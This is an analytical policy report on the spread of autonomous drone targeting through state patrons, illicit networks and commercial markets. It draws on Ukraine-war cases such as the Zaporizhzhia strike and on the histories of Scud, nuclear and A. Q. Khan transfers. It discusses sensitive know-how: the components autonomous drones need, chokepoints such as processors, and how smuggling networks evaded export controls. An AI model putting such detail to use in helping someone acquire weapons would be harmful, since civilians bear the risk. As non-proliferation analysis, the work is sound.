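# How autonomous weapons capability spreads through state patrons and illicit networks

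## What is autonomous targeting, and what must an actor obtain to have it?

Autonomous targeting is a weapon's ability to detect, select or follow a target, wholly or partly with its own sensors and software. Such a weapon needs a sensor, a way to process what the sensor picks up, and a trigger for the explosive, as Zachary Kallenborn notes in Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*. Simple versions existed before computers. The pressure-triggered landmines that Confederate troops laid in the American Civil War had all three components.

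Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, autonomous targeting has moved into small, cheap drones. Both armies jam the radio links that pilots use to fly drones and the satellite signals that drones use to navigate, so a drone that can do some of the flying or navigating on its own is more likely to reach its target. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) judges that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, though both sides have fielded drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and steer themselves to the target.

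Other states and armed groups will want what those two armies have. The spread of a weapon to actors that did not develop it is called proliferation. Governments have spent decades trying to slow the proliferation of nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. How much of their experience applies to autonomous targeting depends on what is spreading and what a new actor must obtain.

### Four abilities under one name

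People use the word "autonomous" loosely. In Ukraine it covers any platform with basic autonomous functions, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri. The word can refer to at least four different abilities, which are at very different stages of development.

Navigation without satellite signals is not strictly part of targeting, but a drone must reach the right area before it can find its own target. Jamming can ruin weapons that depend on those signals. Kostiuk and colleagues report that the accuracy of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, fell from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. One remedy is to match the view from an onboard camera against stored images of the terrain, as cruise missiles have done for decades. *The Uninhabited War in Ukraine*, a study by the International Institute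 for Strategic Studies (IISS), credits recent hardware and software with bringing this method to small, low-cost aircraft, though changes in the terrain and low-level flight still cause trouble. The company Vermeer makes drones for Ukraine that navigate this way, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. By 2025 nearly all new Ukrainian drones and guided munitions had some protection against jamming, whether visual navigation, motion sensors or jam-resistant receivers.

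Terminal guidance is automatic steering over the last stretch of flight, after a human or a program has designated the target. Typically a pilot selects a vehicle on the screen and hands over control, and the software steers the drone towards it for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain is most likely to cut the pilot's link. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes Ukrainian troops already using such software. Russia's Lancet also has automatic guidance. It is a loitering munition, a one-way attack drone (an uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself when it strikes) that can wait over an area before attacking.

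This ability is common in 2026 and spreading, but it is not yet standard. In July, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), from the newsletter Trench Art, described autonomous attack drones hitting Russian supply lines. However, human pilots flew most drones as of June, according to *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

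Letting software select targets from a list of types is a bigger step, because it can take the human out of the final choice. Developers train a recognition model on images of certain objects, operators send the drone towards an area, and the software picks out objects that match. A drone can also select a target without immediately attacking it. Ukraine's Saker Scout can identify up to 64 types of military target, and Kostiuk and colleagues describe it as passing on coordinates for strikes.

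The best-documented case of a drone that went further is Russian. On 6 July 2026 a small drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that its operators had programmed it to fly to that station, where the software selected the exact aim point, most likely propane tanks. The drone then hit a wall. The evidence is unusually direct. Ukrainian officials found no antenna in the wreckage, but they found an unencrypted commercial minicomputer, so they could examine the stored terrain images and the types of target the model had learned.

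Reports differ on what was new about the strike. Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, calls it the first recorded Russian use of a fully autonomous attack drone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Kramer, more narrowly, that it would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians. The narrower claim is safer because, months earlier, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* had concluded that Russia had "likely" already fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. It inferred this because intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, had enough computing power to run recognition software, and seemed to select targets independently in flight.

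The evidence for other cases is weaker. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, has said that around mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without human approval. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's recently ousted defence minister, told Kramer that Ukraine had tested full autonomy, which makes the story more plausible but does not confirm it. In an older, disputed case, a UN report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone as hunting down fighters autonomously in Libya in 2020. Turkey denies having used it in that way. Attacks in which no human makes the final choice do happen, but they are rare, and outsiders can seldom prove them.

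Coordinated groups of drones are the least mature of the four. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer lets several drones divide up routes, roles and timing. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Ukraine's Arms Monitor summarises, one Ukrainian officer's unit had used it in more than 100 operations, usually with three drones, and other units had flown up to eight. With the software, three people can run a mission that would otherwise take nine. Several Russian V2Us circled together before one attack, and the brightly coloured wing markings found on their wreckage may have helped them keep track of one another. None of this is a swarm in the sense of hundreds of drones reacting to events as one body. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence institute RUSI, finds that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's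 battlefields.

Actors can acquire these abilities separately and in different orders. For example, a drone can select its own target but still navigate by satellite, and a group of drones can divide tasks among themselves while a human picks every target. The abilities may therefore spread one at a time, as additions to drones that buyers already own.

### What an actor must obtain

An actor first needs an airframe and an explosive, which are the same as for any other attack drone. An actor that already flies piloted drones has both.

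The actor also needs a sensor, usually a camera. Developers told Euromaidan Press that good optics matter as much as software, because recognition becomes unreliable when the target fills only a few pixels of the image. High-quality thermal cameras, which work at night, are expensive, and each drone destroys its camera when it strikes.

The onboard processor runs the software during flight. A drone that relied on a distant data centre would be useless under jamming, so developers compress a model trained on large machines until it fits a small one. More powerful processors weigh more and drain the battery faster, which reduces the drone's range or payload. The module in the Zaporizhzhia drone was an Nvidia product that costs a few hundred dollars and is intended for students, developers and start-ups. It is a dual-use good, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. A government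 cannot ban such goods outright without hurting many customers who pose no threat.

Flight-control software turns the processor's output into movement. It has to keep the aircraft stable and track its position while other programs look for targets. Brian Streem, the head of Vermeer, told Euromaidan Press that his company's image-matching network was "one piece of 35 other things" that must work well.

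A drone needs a recognition model to select targets itself rather than follow what a pilot has marked. The simplest trackers follow a patch of contrast in the image and need no training, Kostiuk and colleagues explain. A model that can tell a tank from a tractor needs many labelled images, which are harder to obtain than raw footage. Drones over Ukraine record terabytes a day, but much of the footage is poor, and sorting and labelling it is among the costliest parts of the work. Ukraine's battlefield information system, Delta, gives it an advantage by gathering the footage in one place. But an officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that models trained on such footage still missed tanks that human pilots could see. Snow can cause errors in a model trained without images of it, as can a coat of paint, which Russia tried on its aircraft after a Ukrainian drone raid in 2025.

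Last, an actor needs people who can integrate, test and repair these parts. A Ukrainian developer who goes by "Walrus" expected the full control system to be a bigger challenge than any single part. Terminal-guidance kits help explain why, since makers tune them to a particular airframe and crews cannot swap them between types in the field. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from one another rather than from documents. Whether AI models that write guidance software can replace some of these people is a separate question.

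Of the items on this list, the processor comes closest to being a chokepoint, an input that few can make and no buyer can do without. Few firms design powerful processors, and Nvidia produces most of the chips behind the world's most advanced AI systems. But Nvidia's small modules are widely available through resellers, including in countries where it does not sell them, which limits how useful a manufacturing chokepoint is to a government. Contrast tracking also does not need hardware of that class.

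How much of the list an actor needs also depends on how many mistakes it will accept, which explains much of the disagreement about how easy autonomous weapons are to make. Kallenborn considers them simple enough for a classroom project. Before the findings from Zaporizhzhia became public, developers at the front told Euromaidan Press that nobody had yet made the whole sequence of searching, identifying and attacking reliable at scale. Both can be right, because a weapon that hits something in roughly the right category is fairly easy to build, but it is hard to build one that can be trusted near civilians or friendly troops. CSIS observes that Russia has kept refining the V2U in combat despite the civilian casualties it causes. An armed group similarly indifferent to those casualties would need less technical capability than a professional army that has to answer for its errors.

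RUSI's *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* groups autonomous weapons in a similar way. Home-made weapons built from commercial parts are the most likely to spread because armed groups can obtain them, but they are fragile, and a single one makes little difference against a modern army. Anyone with enough money can buy ready-made military systems, which do more damage, especially in numbers. The most elaborate systems, designed against specific parts of an opponent's strategic defences, will probably stay with the wealthiest states for now.

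### Holding, making and improving

"Having" a weapon can mean three things. An actor may receive finished weapons and use them until they run out. It may receive a production line, with the designs, tools and training to make more of the same weapon. Or it may be able to improve the weapon without outside help, changing the design as its opponent adapts.

Russia went through all of these with one Iranian model, the Shahed attack drone. It received its first shipment in mid-August 2022, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, and a month later Ukrainian forces recovered a drone that already bore a Russian name, Geran-2. Russia then set up its own production and began to rework the design. For example, it replaced the Iranian antennas that protect the drone's satellite navigation from jamming with Russian ones, and later with more capable ones from China. The switch to Chinese antennas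 shows that an actor can be independent in design and still depend on foreign parts.

The ability to improve a weapon probably matters more for autonomous targeting than it did for missiles. A ballistic missile that worked ten years ago will usually still work. In Ukraine, technical updates and countermeasures often appear within days, according to IISS, and small drones have a short useful life. A client's stockpile of finished drones would become less effective every month against an army that adapts that quickly, but it could stay useful for years against an opponent that does little jamming and rarely disguises its vehicles. Armed groups may well face the second kind of opponent more often, so those with only finished weapons should not be considered harmless.

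A software update can also move a weapon from one level to another. Small Wars Journal points out that an update can greatly expand what a weapon does a week after an army buys it. A supplier could therefore send a client ordinary piloted drones and add target selection later, without a second shipment that could be intercepted.

### Three routes, and two ways to slow them

An actor that did not develop the technology can get it from a state patron, a government that gives or sells weapons, designs, parts or training to a client for political ends. The client can be the larger power, as when Iran supplied Shahed drones to Russia. The actor can also use an illicit procurement network, made up of brokers, front companies and shippers who obtain controlled goods by hiding the real buyer or use. Or it can buy parts and software that are openly sold on the commercial market. In practice, actors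 combine these routes. A patron may supply the airframe while the client buys the cameras openly, and a network may exist only to obtain the one component that sanctions prevent the actor from buying openly.

Governments can use supply-side measures to make the weapon harder to obtain. These include export licences, sanctions, interdiction (seizing a shipment on its way to the buyer) and the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary group of supplier states that restricts exports of missiles and large drones. Demand-side measures try to reduce the desire for the weapon, for example through a security guarantee to a worried state, or a treaty that makes being seen with the weapon damaging to a state's reputation.

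Even when the parts are cheap, the spread of autonomous weapons depends on demand. According to RUSI's assessment of proliferation risk, they will spread only where they offer an advantage over what the buyer already has, and advanced conventional weapons are still better in many areas. An armed group whose enemy does not jam its drones has little reason to pay for autonomy, since a human pilot sees better and costs less. As armies get better at jamming radio links, their enemies have more reason to want drones that can fly without them.

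### How the inputs compare with those of nuclear weapons and missiles

The table compares the inputs for autonomous targeting with the critical inputs for a nuclear weapon and a ballistic missile. "Visible" means outsiders such as inspectors, customs officers or satellite analysts have a fair chance of noticing the input. "Copyable" means anyone who has the input can make another without going back to the supplier. The entries are judgements of degree.

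| Weapon and input | Physical | Visible | Scarce | Copyable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon: fissile material | Yes | Often; plants are large, though some can be hidden | Extremely | No |
| Ballistic missile: engines | Yes | Partly; test firings attract notice | Yes | Slowly, by a skilled factory |
| Ballistic missile: guidance | Mostly | Rarely | Yes, at high accuracy | Software easily, instruments with difficulty |
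| Ballistic missile: propellant | Yes | Partly | Somewhat | The recipe, but not the ingredients |
| Autonomous drone: airframe and explosive | Yes | Rarely, if small | Airframe no, explosive somewhat | Airframe yes |
| Autonomous drone: camera or other sensor | Yes | No | Only the best | No, but easy to buy |
| Autonomous drone: onboard processor | Yes | No | Few makers, many sellers | No |
| Autonomous drone: flight-control software | No | No | Basic versions no | Yes |
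| Autonomous drone: recognition model and data | No | No | Good battlefield data, yes | Yes, almost for free |
| Autonomous drone: skilled people | In person | Rarely | Yes | Slowly, by training |

A nuclear weapon can't be built without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. It also needs a design, but that can be copied like any other document. Governments could therefore concentrate on fissile material, which is hard to make and which inspectors can measure. Missiles are an intermediate case, because they need several difficult components and no single one determines whether an actor can build them.

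An autonomous drone requires no input as hard to obtain as fissile material. Most of the inputs that turn an ordinary drone into one that selects its own targets can be copied, which makes them harder to control. An inspector can seize a crate of airframes, but a recognition model is a file, and a client that receives it from a patron can pass it on to ten others and still have it. Fresh data and skilled people remain scarce. Nuclear and missile programmes also needed skilled people, and one good reason to study them is that they show how far an actor can get with parts and blueprints but without experts.

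Missile and nuclear controls are also useful comparisons because they have been running long enough for their failures to show, whereas autonomous drones have been used in combat for only a few years. Missiles are the closer comparison because long-range attack drones do some of the same work. According to IISS, officials who run Ukraine's long-range drone strikes compare them with cruise missiles and often think the missiles would do better.

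The comparison with nuclear weapons can mislead about scale. One nuclear weapon changes a state's position in the world, so a control that kept the number of nuclear states small was very valuable even if it occasionally failed. The danger from drones with recognition models comes from thousands of them, since a single one changes very little. A control that failed to keep the software secret could therefore still be useful if it kept the number of drones down or their quality poor.

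Outsiders may not know who has autonomous targeting. Seismographs around the world can detect a nuclear test, and radars and satellites can track a missile launch, but a drone whose software made the final choice may look the same from the ground as one whose pilot did. Russia and Ukraine both say that a human stays involved in the decision when their battlefield software proposes targets, but Marina Miron of King's College London told Al Jazeera that it is impossible to find out how far this is true. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could tell only because they had the wreckage and could read the minicomputer inside.

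## How did state patrons spread missiles and nuclear weapons technology?

The spread of the Scud, a Soviet ballistic missile with a range of about 280 km, is one of the best-documented cases of a weapon passing from patron to client. The Soviet Union sold it to allies in the Middle East. One of them, Egypt, passed a few to North Korea, which copied them and began exporting the copies. Some of North Korea's customers now make their own missiles.

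### From Moscow to Pyongyang

The Soviet Union dominated the trade in complete ballistic missiles in the 1970s and 1980s, selling mainly to Arab states. These exports brought it significant economic and political rewards, according to Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997).

North Korea wanted ballistic missiles too, but it was on poor terms with Moscow. *A History of Ballistic Missile Development in the DPRK* (Bermudez, 1999) describes in detail what the country did instead, though much of the account rests on interviews with unnamed people. In 1975 North Korea asked China for missiles. China had no suitable model, so it began designing one with a range of 600 km and apparently let a few North Koreans into the design bureau. The project ended in 1978, after the general behind it lost his post.

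Egypt was North Korea's remaining option for getting Scud missiles. It had fallen out with Moscow and owed North Korea for its help in the 1973 war against Israel. Egypt sent a small number of Scuds with launch vehicles and support equipment in 1979 or 1980, according to Bermudez, and the two countries agreed to exchange engineers. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *North Korea's Scud Story* dates the transfer a few years earlier. Bermudez gives no price and thinks the missiles may have been part of a barter for North Korean arms and spare parts.

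North Korea apparently never fired the Egyptian missiles. Its engineers used them as models and finished their first prototypes in early 1984. Three of the six they launched that year failed. The prototypes probably combined North Korean airframes and fuel tanks with engines and guidance systems taken from the original Scuds. Production of the finished copy, the Hwasong 5, began slowly in 1985 and reached full scale in 1986.

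North Korea therefore took about four or five years to get from a sample to a prototype, and about two more to reach full production. Its technicians had already been assembling and maintaining Soviet anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles since the 1960s, and China trained its engineers and supplied good machine tools.

Analysts disagree about how much North Korea did by itself. Schiller (2019), in *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program*, concludes from launches, imagery and designs that the Soviet Union and later Russia supported the programme, and that Russian engineers worked on it in North Korea. Bermudez finds no evidence of Soviet help with the Hwasong 5, though he accepts that Russian engineers helped design the engine of a larger successor, the No-dong. North Korea started production after only six test flights, half of them failures, which supports Schiller's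 view, although a close copy needs less testing than a new design. If Schiller is right, North Korea moved quickly because a patron's engineers helped, and its short timetable doesn't show how fast a poor country could copy a missile unaided.

### Missiles first, then factories

Iran was North Korea's first big customer. It was at war with Iraq, and in 1985 it agreed to help finance North Korea's missile programme in exchange for technology and an option to buy missiles. Two years later it signed a $500 million arms deal that included 90 to 100 Hwasong 5s and, apparently, help in setting up an assembly plant. Iran fired about 77 of the missiles over 52 days in 1988, nearly all of them at Iraqi cities. The Hwasong 5 was a copy of a missile that North Korea had received from Egypt, which supported Iraq in the war.

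Other buyers were less satisfied. In 1989 the United Arab Emirates bought 25 missiles, artillery and munitions for $160 million, but disliked the quality of the missiles and put them in storage. Syria turned to North Korea after failing to get a more modern missile from the Soviet Union. Bermudez estimates that Syria received 60 Hwasong 6 missiles, which have a range of 500 km, and 12 launchers from 1991 onwards. The Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Milestones* lists 24 missiles and 20 launchers in 1991–92, plus others shipped through Iran. The Syrians had serious trouble with the guidance system and eventually went to China for replacements or upgrades.

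A Hwasong missile cost roughly $1.5 million to $2 million. Bermudez estimates that North Korea exported 250 missiles and related technology, together worth $580 million, to Egypt, Iran, Libya and Syria between 1987 and 1992.

North Korea also sold the means to make missiles. *International Missile Trade* (Hayes, 1993) lists the ability to design and build a missile factory as an important export, along with training in how to use missiles in war. By the time the Hwasong 5 went into production, Egypt had all the documents it needed to make the missile too. Iran received similar documents, and North Korea helped Syria build factories near Aleppo and Hamah.

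North Korea's missile exports appear to have shifted in the 1990s from complete missiles towards parts and materials. In *Ballistic Trajectory* (2011), Pollack used unclassified US government data to reconstruct deliveries of about 1,200 ballistic missiles to developing countries between 1987 and 2009. More than 40% came from North Korea, which delivered over 80% of its share before 1994. Seizures of North Korean missile parts and materials peaked between 1996 and 2000, when deliveries of whole missiles were at their lowest. Seizures are an imperfect guide because they also depend on how hard governments are looking, but the pattern fits what is known of the buyers. In *North Korea's Shrinking Role in the Global Missile Market* (2011), Pollack finds that five of the seven countries that had bought complete missiles mostly moved on to buying factories, parts and materials.

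A client with its own missile factory could still depend on foreign help for years. In about 1994, Iran received either parts for the No-dong, a missile with a range of 1,000 km or more, or a few complete No-dongs. Its engineers extended the design's range to 1,600 km and first flew the modified missile in 2004, according to 38 North's *North Korea-Iran Missile Cooperation* (2016). That took a decade, even though Russian and Ukrainian specialists helped the Iranian programme in the late 1990s. In 2011, US intelligence still thought Iran was almost certainly getting key components from abroad.

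Pakistan appeared to move faster. According to Bermudez, it agreed in 1995 to buy 12 to 25 No-dongs and key components, and received most of the order in 1996. In April 1998 it tested a missile called the Ghauri, which it said it had designed and built. Bermudez writes that the Ghauri was a No-dong made in North Korea, in which case the test did not show that Pakistan could make the missile itself.

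### Nuclear help between states

States have passed on nuclear technology in much the same way. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig calls the most dangerous kind of assistance "sensitive nuclear assistance". It covers helping to design or build a weapon, supplying significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and helping to build plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. The table gives three cases from *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009).

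| Patron and client | What passed | Client's first weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union to China, 1958–60 | Key components for enrichment and plutonium plants; training | Tested in 1964 |
| France to Israel, 1959–65 | A reactor and plutonium plant at Dimona; a weapon design; training; access to French tests | Assembled by 1967 |
| China to Pakistan, 1981–86 | Highly enriched uranium; enrichment technology; a weapon design | Assembled in about 1990, tested in 1998 |

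The clients took six to nine years to get from the first help to their first weapon. Kroenig finds that patrons have often supplied sensitive technology at little or no cost, for strategic reasons. The Soviet Union, for example, "loaned" China its components. Patrons also sent experts. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant was fully working, which gave the Pakistanis tacit knowledge that they could not have got from blueprints.

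As with the Scud, countries that received nuclear technology later supplied it to others. China had been a recipient before it helped Pakistan, and Pakistan, with the help of the scientist A. Q. Khan, supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### Does help get a client the bomb?

China, Israel and Pakistan might have built nuclear weapons without a patron, but later. Kroenig estimated how much difference help makes by comparing states that received it with states that did not, using yearly data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He used a hazard model, which estimates how a state's risk of acquiring its first nuclear weapon in a given year varies with its circumstances. The model controlled for wealth, industry, military rivalries, nuclear-armed allies, type of government and openness to trade.

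A state that had received sensitive assistance had about eight times the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons as a similar state that had not, an increase of 711%. Among the 18 states that had weapons programmes, assistance made the risk a little over four times as high, an increase of 338%. The smaller figure is probably the better guide for policy, because it leaves out the many states that never tried to get the bomb. Domestic industry had a much larger effect. States that made their own steel and had plenty of electricity had about 31 times the risk of states that did not.

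These estimates rest on very few cases, since only nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period and only three of those had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig's result held when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time, but the standard error for the 18-state comparison implies a 95% range from about 1.1 to about 17 times the risk. The study is good evidence that assistance raises the risk, but its estimate of the size of the effect is very imprecise.

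Patrons may also choose clients who are likely to succeed without help. Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching recipients with similar states that had received no help, and the estimated effect rose to more than 1,200%. But matching can only account for what a researcher has measured, and a government's determination is hard to measure.

Kroenig's list of recipients also makes foreign help look less effective than the headline figures do. Of the 12 countries on it, which include Japan, Brazil, Taiwan and Algeria, only three had the bomb by 2000. North Korea followed in 2006. Kroenig cites Egypt as a state that failed because it lacked substantial foreign help, yet his list shows France helping it with plutonium technology from 1980.

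Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, doubts that assistance helps so much. In 2005 he argued that recipients without the tacit knowledge gained from long experience would still struggle, and he later argued that assistance can even hold a programme back. This could happen if a client commits its money and best engineers to imported equipment that they cannot repair or adapt, when they might have learned more by building something simpler. Kroenig answers that a patron can also supply the experience, as China did in Pakistan. The two views are compatible if the value of help depends on whether skilled people come with the equipment.

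Matthew Fuhrmann has studied civilian nuclear cooperation, which Kroenig's measure mostly leaves out. Using more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, he found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced a security threat. On this account, civilian help makes weapons more tempting as well as easier to build, because a state with reactors and trained physicists has less work left to do. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the Journal of Global Security Studies, objects that such findings overshadow how nuclear supply has supported non-proliferation. A supplier can attach conditions to its help, and a client that depends on foreign fuel or equipment could lose access to it by breaking them.

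### Why patrons help, and why they hold back

Kroenig argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that a state's strategic position best predicts whether it will give sensitive nuclear assistance. States are more likely to help when they share an enemy with the client, are not much stronger than the client, and are less exposed to pressure from a superpower.

In each of the three cases above, the supplier and recipient shared an enemy. The Soviet Union feared an American attack on China after the 1958 crisis over Taiwan, France and Israel had fought Egypt together in 1956, and China and Pakistan had each fought India. Relative strength also matters. A powerful state loses more when other states get the bomb, because it can no longer threaten or invade those states as easily. The historian Wellerstein notes in a review of Kroenig's work that both the United States and the Soviet Union lobbied against an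 Israeli bomb.

The pattern has exceptions. The Soviet Union was far stronger than China but helped it until the two fell out. Wellerstein also points out that the United States effectively accepted that Britain's part in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, would lead to a British bomb. Kroenig does not count this as sensitive assistance, so his results depend partly on how he defines the term.

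Money seems to matter more for missile exports than for civilian nuclear exports. Fuhrmann found that strategic rather than economic concerns drive exports of civilian nuclear technology, but North Korea has openly said that it exports missiles to earn foreign currency. *Beyond Nonproliferation* (Ellis 2001) explains that Russia's struggling defence and nuclear industries also needed foreign customers in the 1990s. To try to outbid Iran, one of those customers, Washington let Russia sell commercial satellite launches worth $50 million to $100 million each. It also gave Moscow intelligence on the Russian organisations involved. In January 1998 Russia adopted a catch-all control, which required a licence even for unlisted goods if the exporter knew or suspected a weapons use. A year later, the American envoy who had reported "steady progress" said it had halted.

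A patron may also withhold weapons because it cannot control what the client does next. Bermudez thinks Moscow probably refused North Korea's requests for Scuds in the mid-1980s because it feared raising regional tensions. The refusal made little difference because Egypt had already supplied the samples and North Korea was flying its own copies. A client's promise not to pass weapons on is most reliable while the client still needs its patron, and Egypt no longer needed Moscow.

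Pressure from a stronger ally can work when the ally has something better to offer. In the 1980s, South Korea was developing a missile with a 250 km range. Under American pressure, it limited the range to 180 km and deployed only one unit, and it received more military aid in return. Pollack partly attributes the declining interest of some Arab buyers to similar pressure, since they could get combat aircraft and missile defences from the West instead. The United States had no comparable offer for Iran or Syria.

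### China's pledges

In 1988 it emerged that China had sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 km, after the United States had refused to sell the Saudis a much shorter-range missile. China pledged in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000 to end missile exports, according to two former American officials quoted in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018). Chinese firms still continued to sell industrial technology useful for missiles to Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Libya.

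In August 2002 China published a list of controlled missile exports that closely matched the list used by the main group of supplier states, but the transfers continued. The United States imposed sanctions on the state-owned arms company China North Industries in 2003 for supplying Iran, on another firm in 2004, and on others as late as 2017 over North Korea.

Even one of the apparent successes is doubtful. Spector credits diplomacy for China's 1992 decision not to transfer M-9 and M-11 missiles to Pakistan. But Bermudez records that in August 1993 the United States sanctioned a Pakistani laboratory because Pakistan had acquired M-11s.

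The pledges may still have changed what China sold. In Pollack's data, only North Korea delivered complete ballistic missiles to the Middle East between 1994 and 2008. But a trade in parts, materials and machinery continued, which is harder to spot and easier for a government to blame on private firms. American officials generally say that Beijing means to enforce its rules but cannot police so large an economy. Spector is less sure, because the transfers went on for so long.

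### Why secondary suppliers escape the controls

A secondary supplier is a state that receives a weapons technology and later exports it. North Korea is the clearest example, though Ellis uses the term more loosely and includes Russia. He argues that the advanced industrial states designed export-control groups to restrict the sale of their own technology, and that secondary suppliers trade largely outside these groups. North Korea never joined one, so it was not bound by their rules and did not risk expulsion for its exports.

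Its goods also did not need to pass through a country that would check them. In June 1999 Indian customs officers, acting on intelligence, boarded the Ku Wol San, a North Korean ship that had stopped at the port of Kandla to unload sugar. They found 148 crates listed as water purification machinery that actually held machine tools, missile parts and blueprints for the Scud. North Korea said the crates were bound for Malta, but Ellis thinks Pakistan was more likely. The search was possible only because the ship had stopped in India, Pakistan's rival. A cargo plane flying directly between the partners would have avoided that risk, and North Korea delivered some of Syria's missiles by air.

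Sanctions had little effect on companies that did no business with the West. In June 1996 the United States sanctioned the North Korean trading company Changgwang Sinyong over its missile dealings with Iran. The company had just delivered most of the No-dong missiles Pakistan had ordered, and in 1998 Washington sanctioned it again for that sale.

The original suppliers kept some hold over North Korea because it still needed foreign goods. The Hwasong 6 used a special stainless steel from the Soviet Union and later Russia. The Hwasong 6's launch vehicles had Japanese power units, and the No-dong's launch vehicles reportedly used Italian trucks and Austrian cranes. Apart from the steel, these were ordinary commercial products, and a seller could easily have mistaken the buyer for a construction firm.

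Each new producer made the controls harder to run. By 2011 Iran was marketing its own missiles, as a Pakistani laboratory had reportedly been doing since 1999. Syria, which had been a client of both Moscow and Pyongyang, was accused of giving Scuds to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group.

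## How did black-market networks work, and where did they fail?

A. Q. Khan ran the best-known illicit procurement network, which supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. He built it in the 1970s to buy equipment for Pakistan's nuclear programme and began selling through it as well in the 1980s. It collapsed in 2003–04.

Its main product was the gas centrifuge, a tube that spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate the kind of uranium that bombs need from a slightly heavier kind. One machine separates very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in groups called cascades. Centrifuges suit a secret programme because a plant uses little electricity, leaks almost no gas and can fit in an ordinary industrial building (Physics Today, 2008).

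### From buying to selling

Khan took his designs from Urenco, a company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded in 1971 to enrich uranium for power stations. While working for one of its Dutch engineering contractors, he gained access to classified centrifuge drawings in 1974. One veteran of the programme told Nuclear Engineering International that Urenco's Dutch partner had shown Khan so much because it was in a hurry to get a German model running. Khan left for Pakistan with the designs in 1975 and also took a list of the companies that made the parts, according to *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004).

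The list mattered as much as the drawings, because Pakistan's industry could not make most of the parts. Khan recruited foreign businessmen and engineers to find them, mainly in Europe. Between 1977 and 1980 Pakistan obtained a whole West German plant for turning uranium powder into the gas that centrifuges use. Export controls had a large gap at the time, because the main group of nuclear supplier states did not publish guidelines for dual-use goods until 1992 (Hobbs and Young, 2015, *Calling All Actors*). Pakistan began making highly enriched uranium in 1985 or 1986, about ten years after Khan's return.

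By then he was already looking for customers. In January 1984 he offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official, who turned it down because Libya lacked the people and the industry, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the UN's nuclear inspectors. Iran became the first major customer in 1987, when it bought designs and sample machines. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary offered the Iraqis a weapon design and help enriching uranium, but they suspected a sting and did not buy.

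*The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) attributes Khan's sales to a desire for profit, a wish to bring his foreign partners more business, and his resentment of Western nuclear controls. Khan also had surplus centrifuges to sell, because Pakistan was replacing its first model, the P-1, with the P-2, which had about twice the output. In 1994 and 1995, Iran received two shipping containers of used P-1s for about $3 million, which an Iranian brought to Dubai in two briefcases.

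### Dubai, Malaysia and the European suppliers

The story of the briefcases comes from B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan who ran his family's computer business in Dubai. He met Khan while selling air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. A report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) sets out Tahir's account of the network. The account is detailed, but Tahir had reason to play down his own part.

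The network stored and shipped equipment through Dubai, where goods in the free-trade zone faced few checks. Most of the equipment that inspectors later found in Libya had passed through the zone, some more than once. The European members were mostly engineers and owners of small firms, and several had known Khan since the 1970s or early 1980s. They supplied machine tools, valves and electrical equipment, and knew which other firms could make a part. Tahir described a loose group without a rigid hierarchy.

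The network turned to Malaysia when Libya ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, an order that Pakistan's surplus stock could not fill. Each centrifuge has roughly 100 different components, so the network had to find about a million parts. Tahir gave some of the work to Scomi Precision Engineering, a factory with about 30 permanent staff, in an order worth 13 million ringgit (about $3.4 million at the time). The factory made 14 types of component and shipped them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. A Swiss engineer supervised the work and kept control of the drawings.

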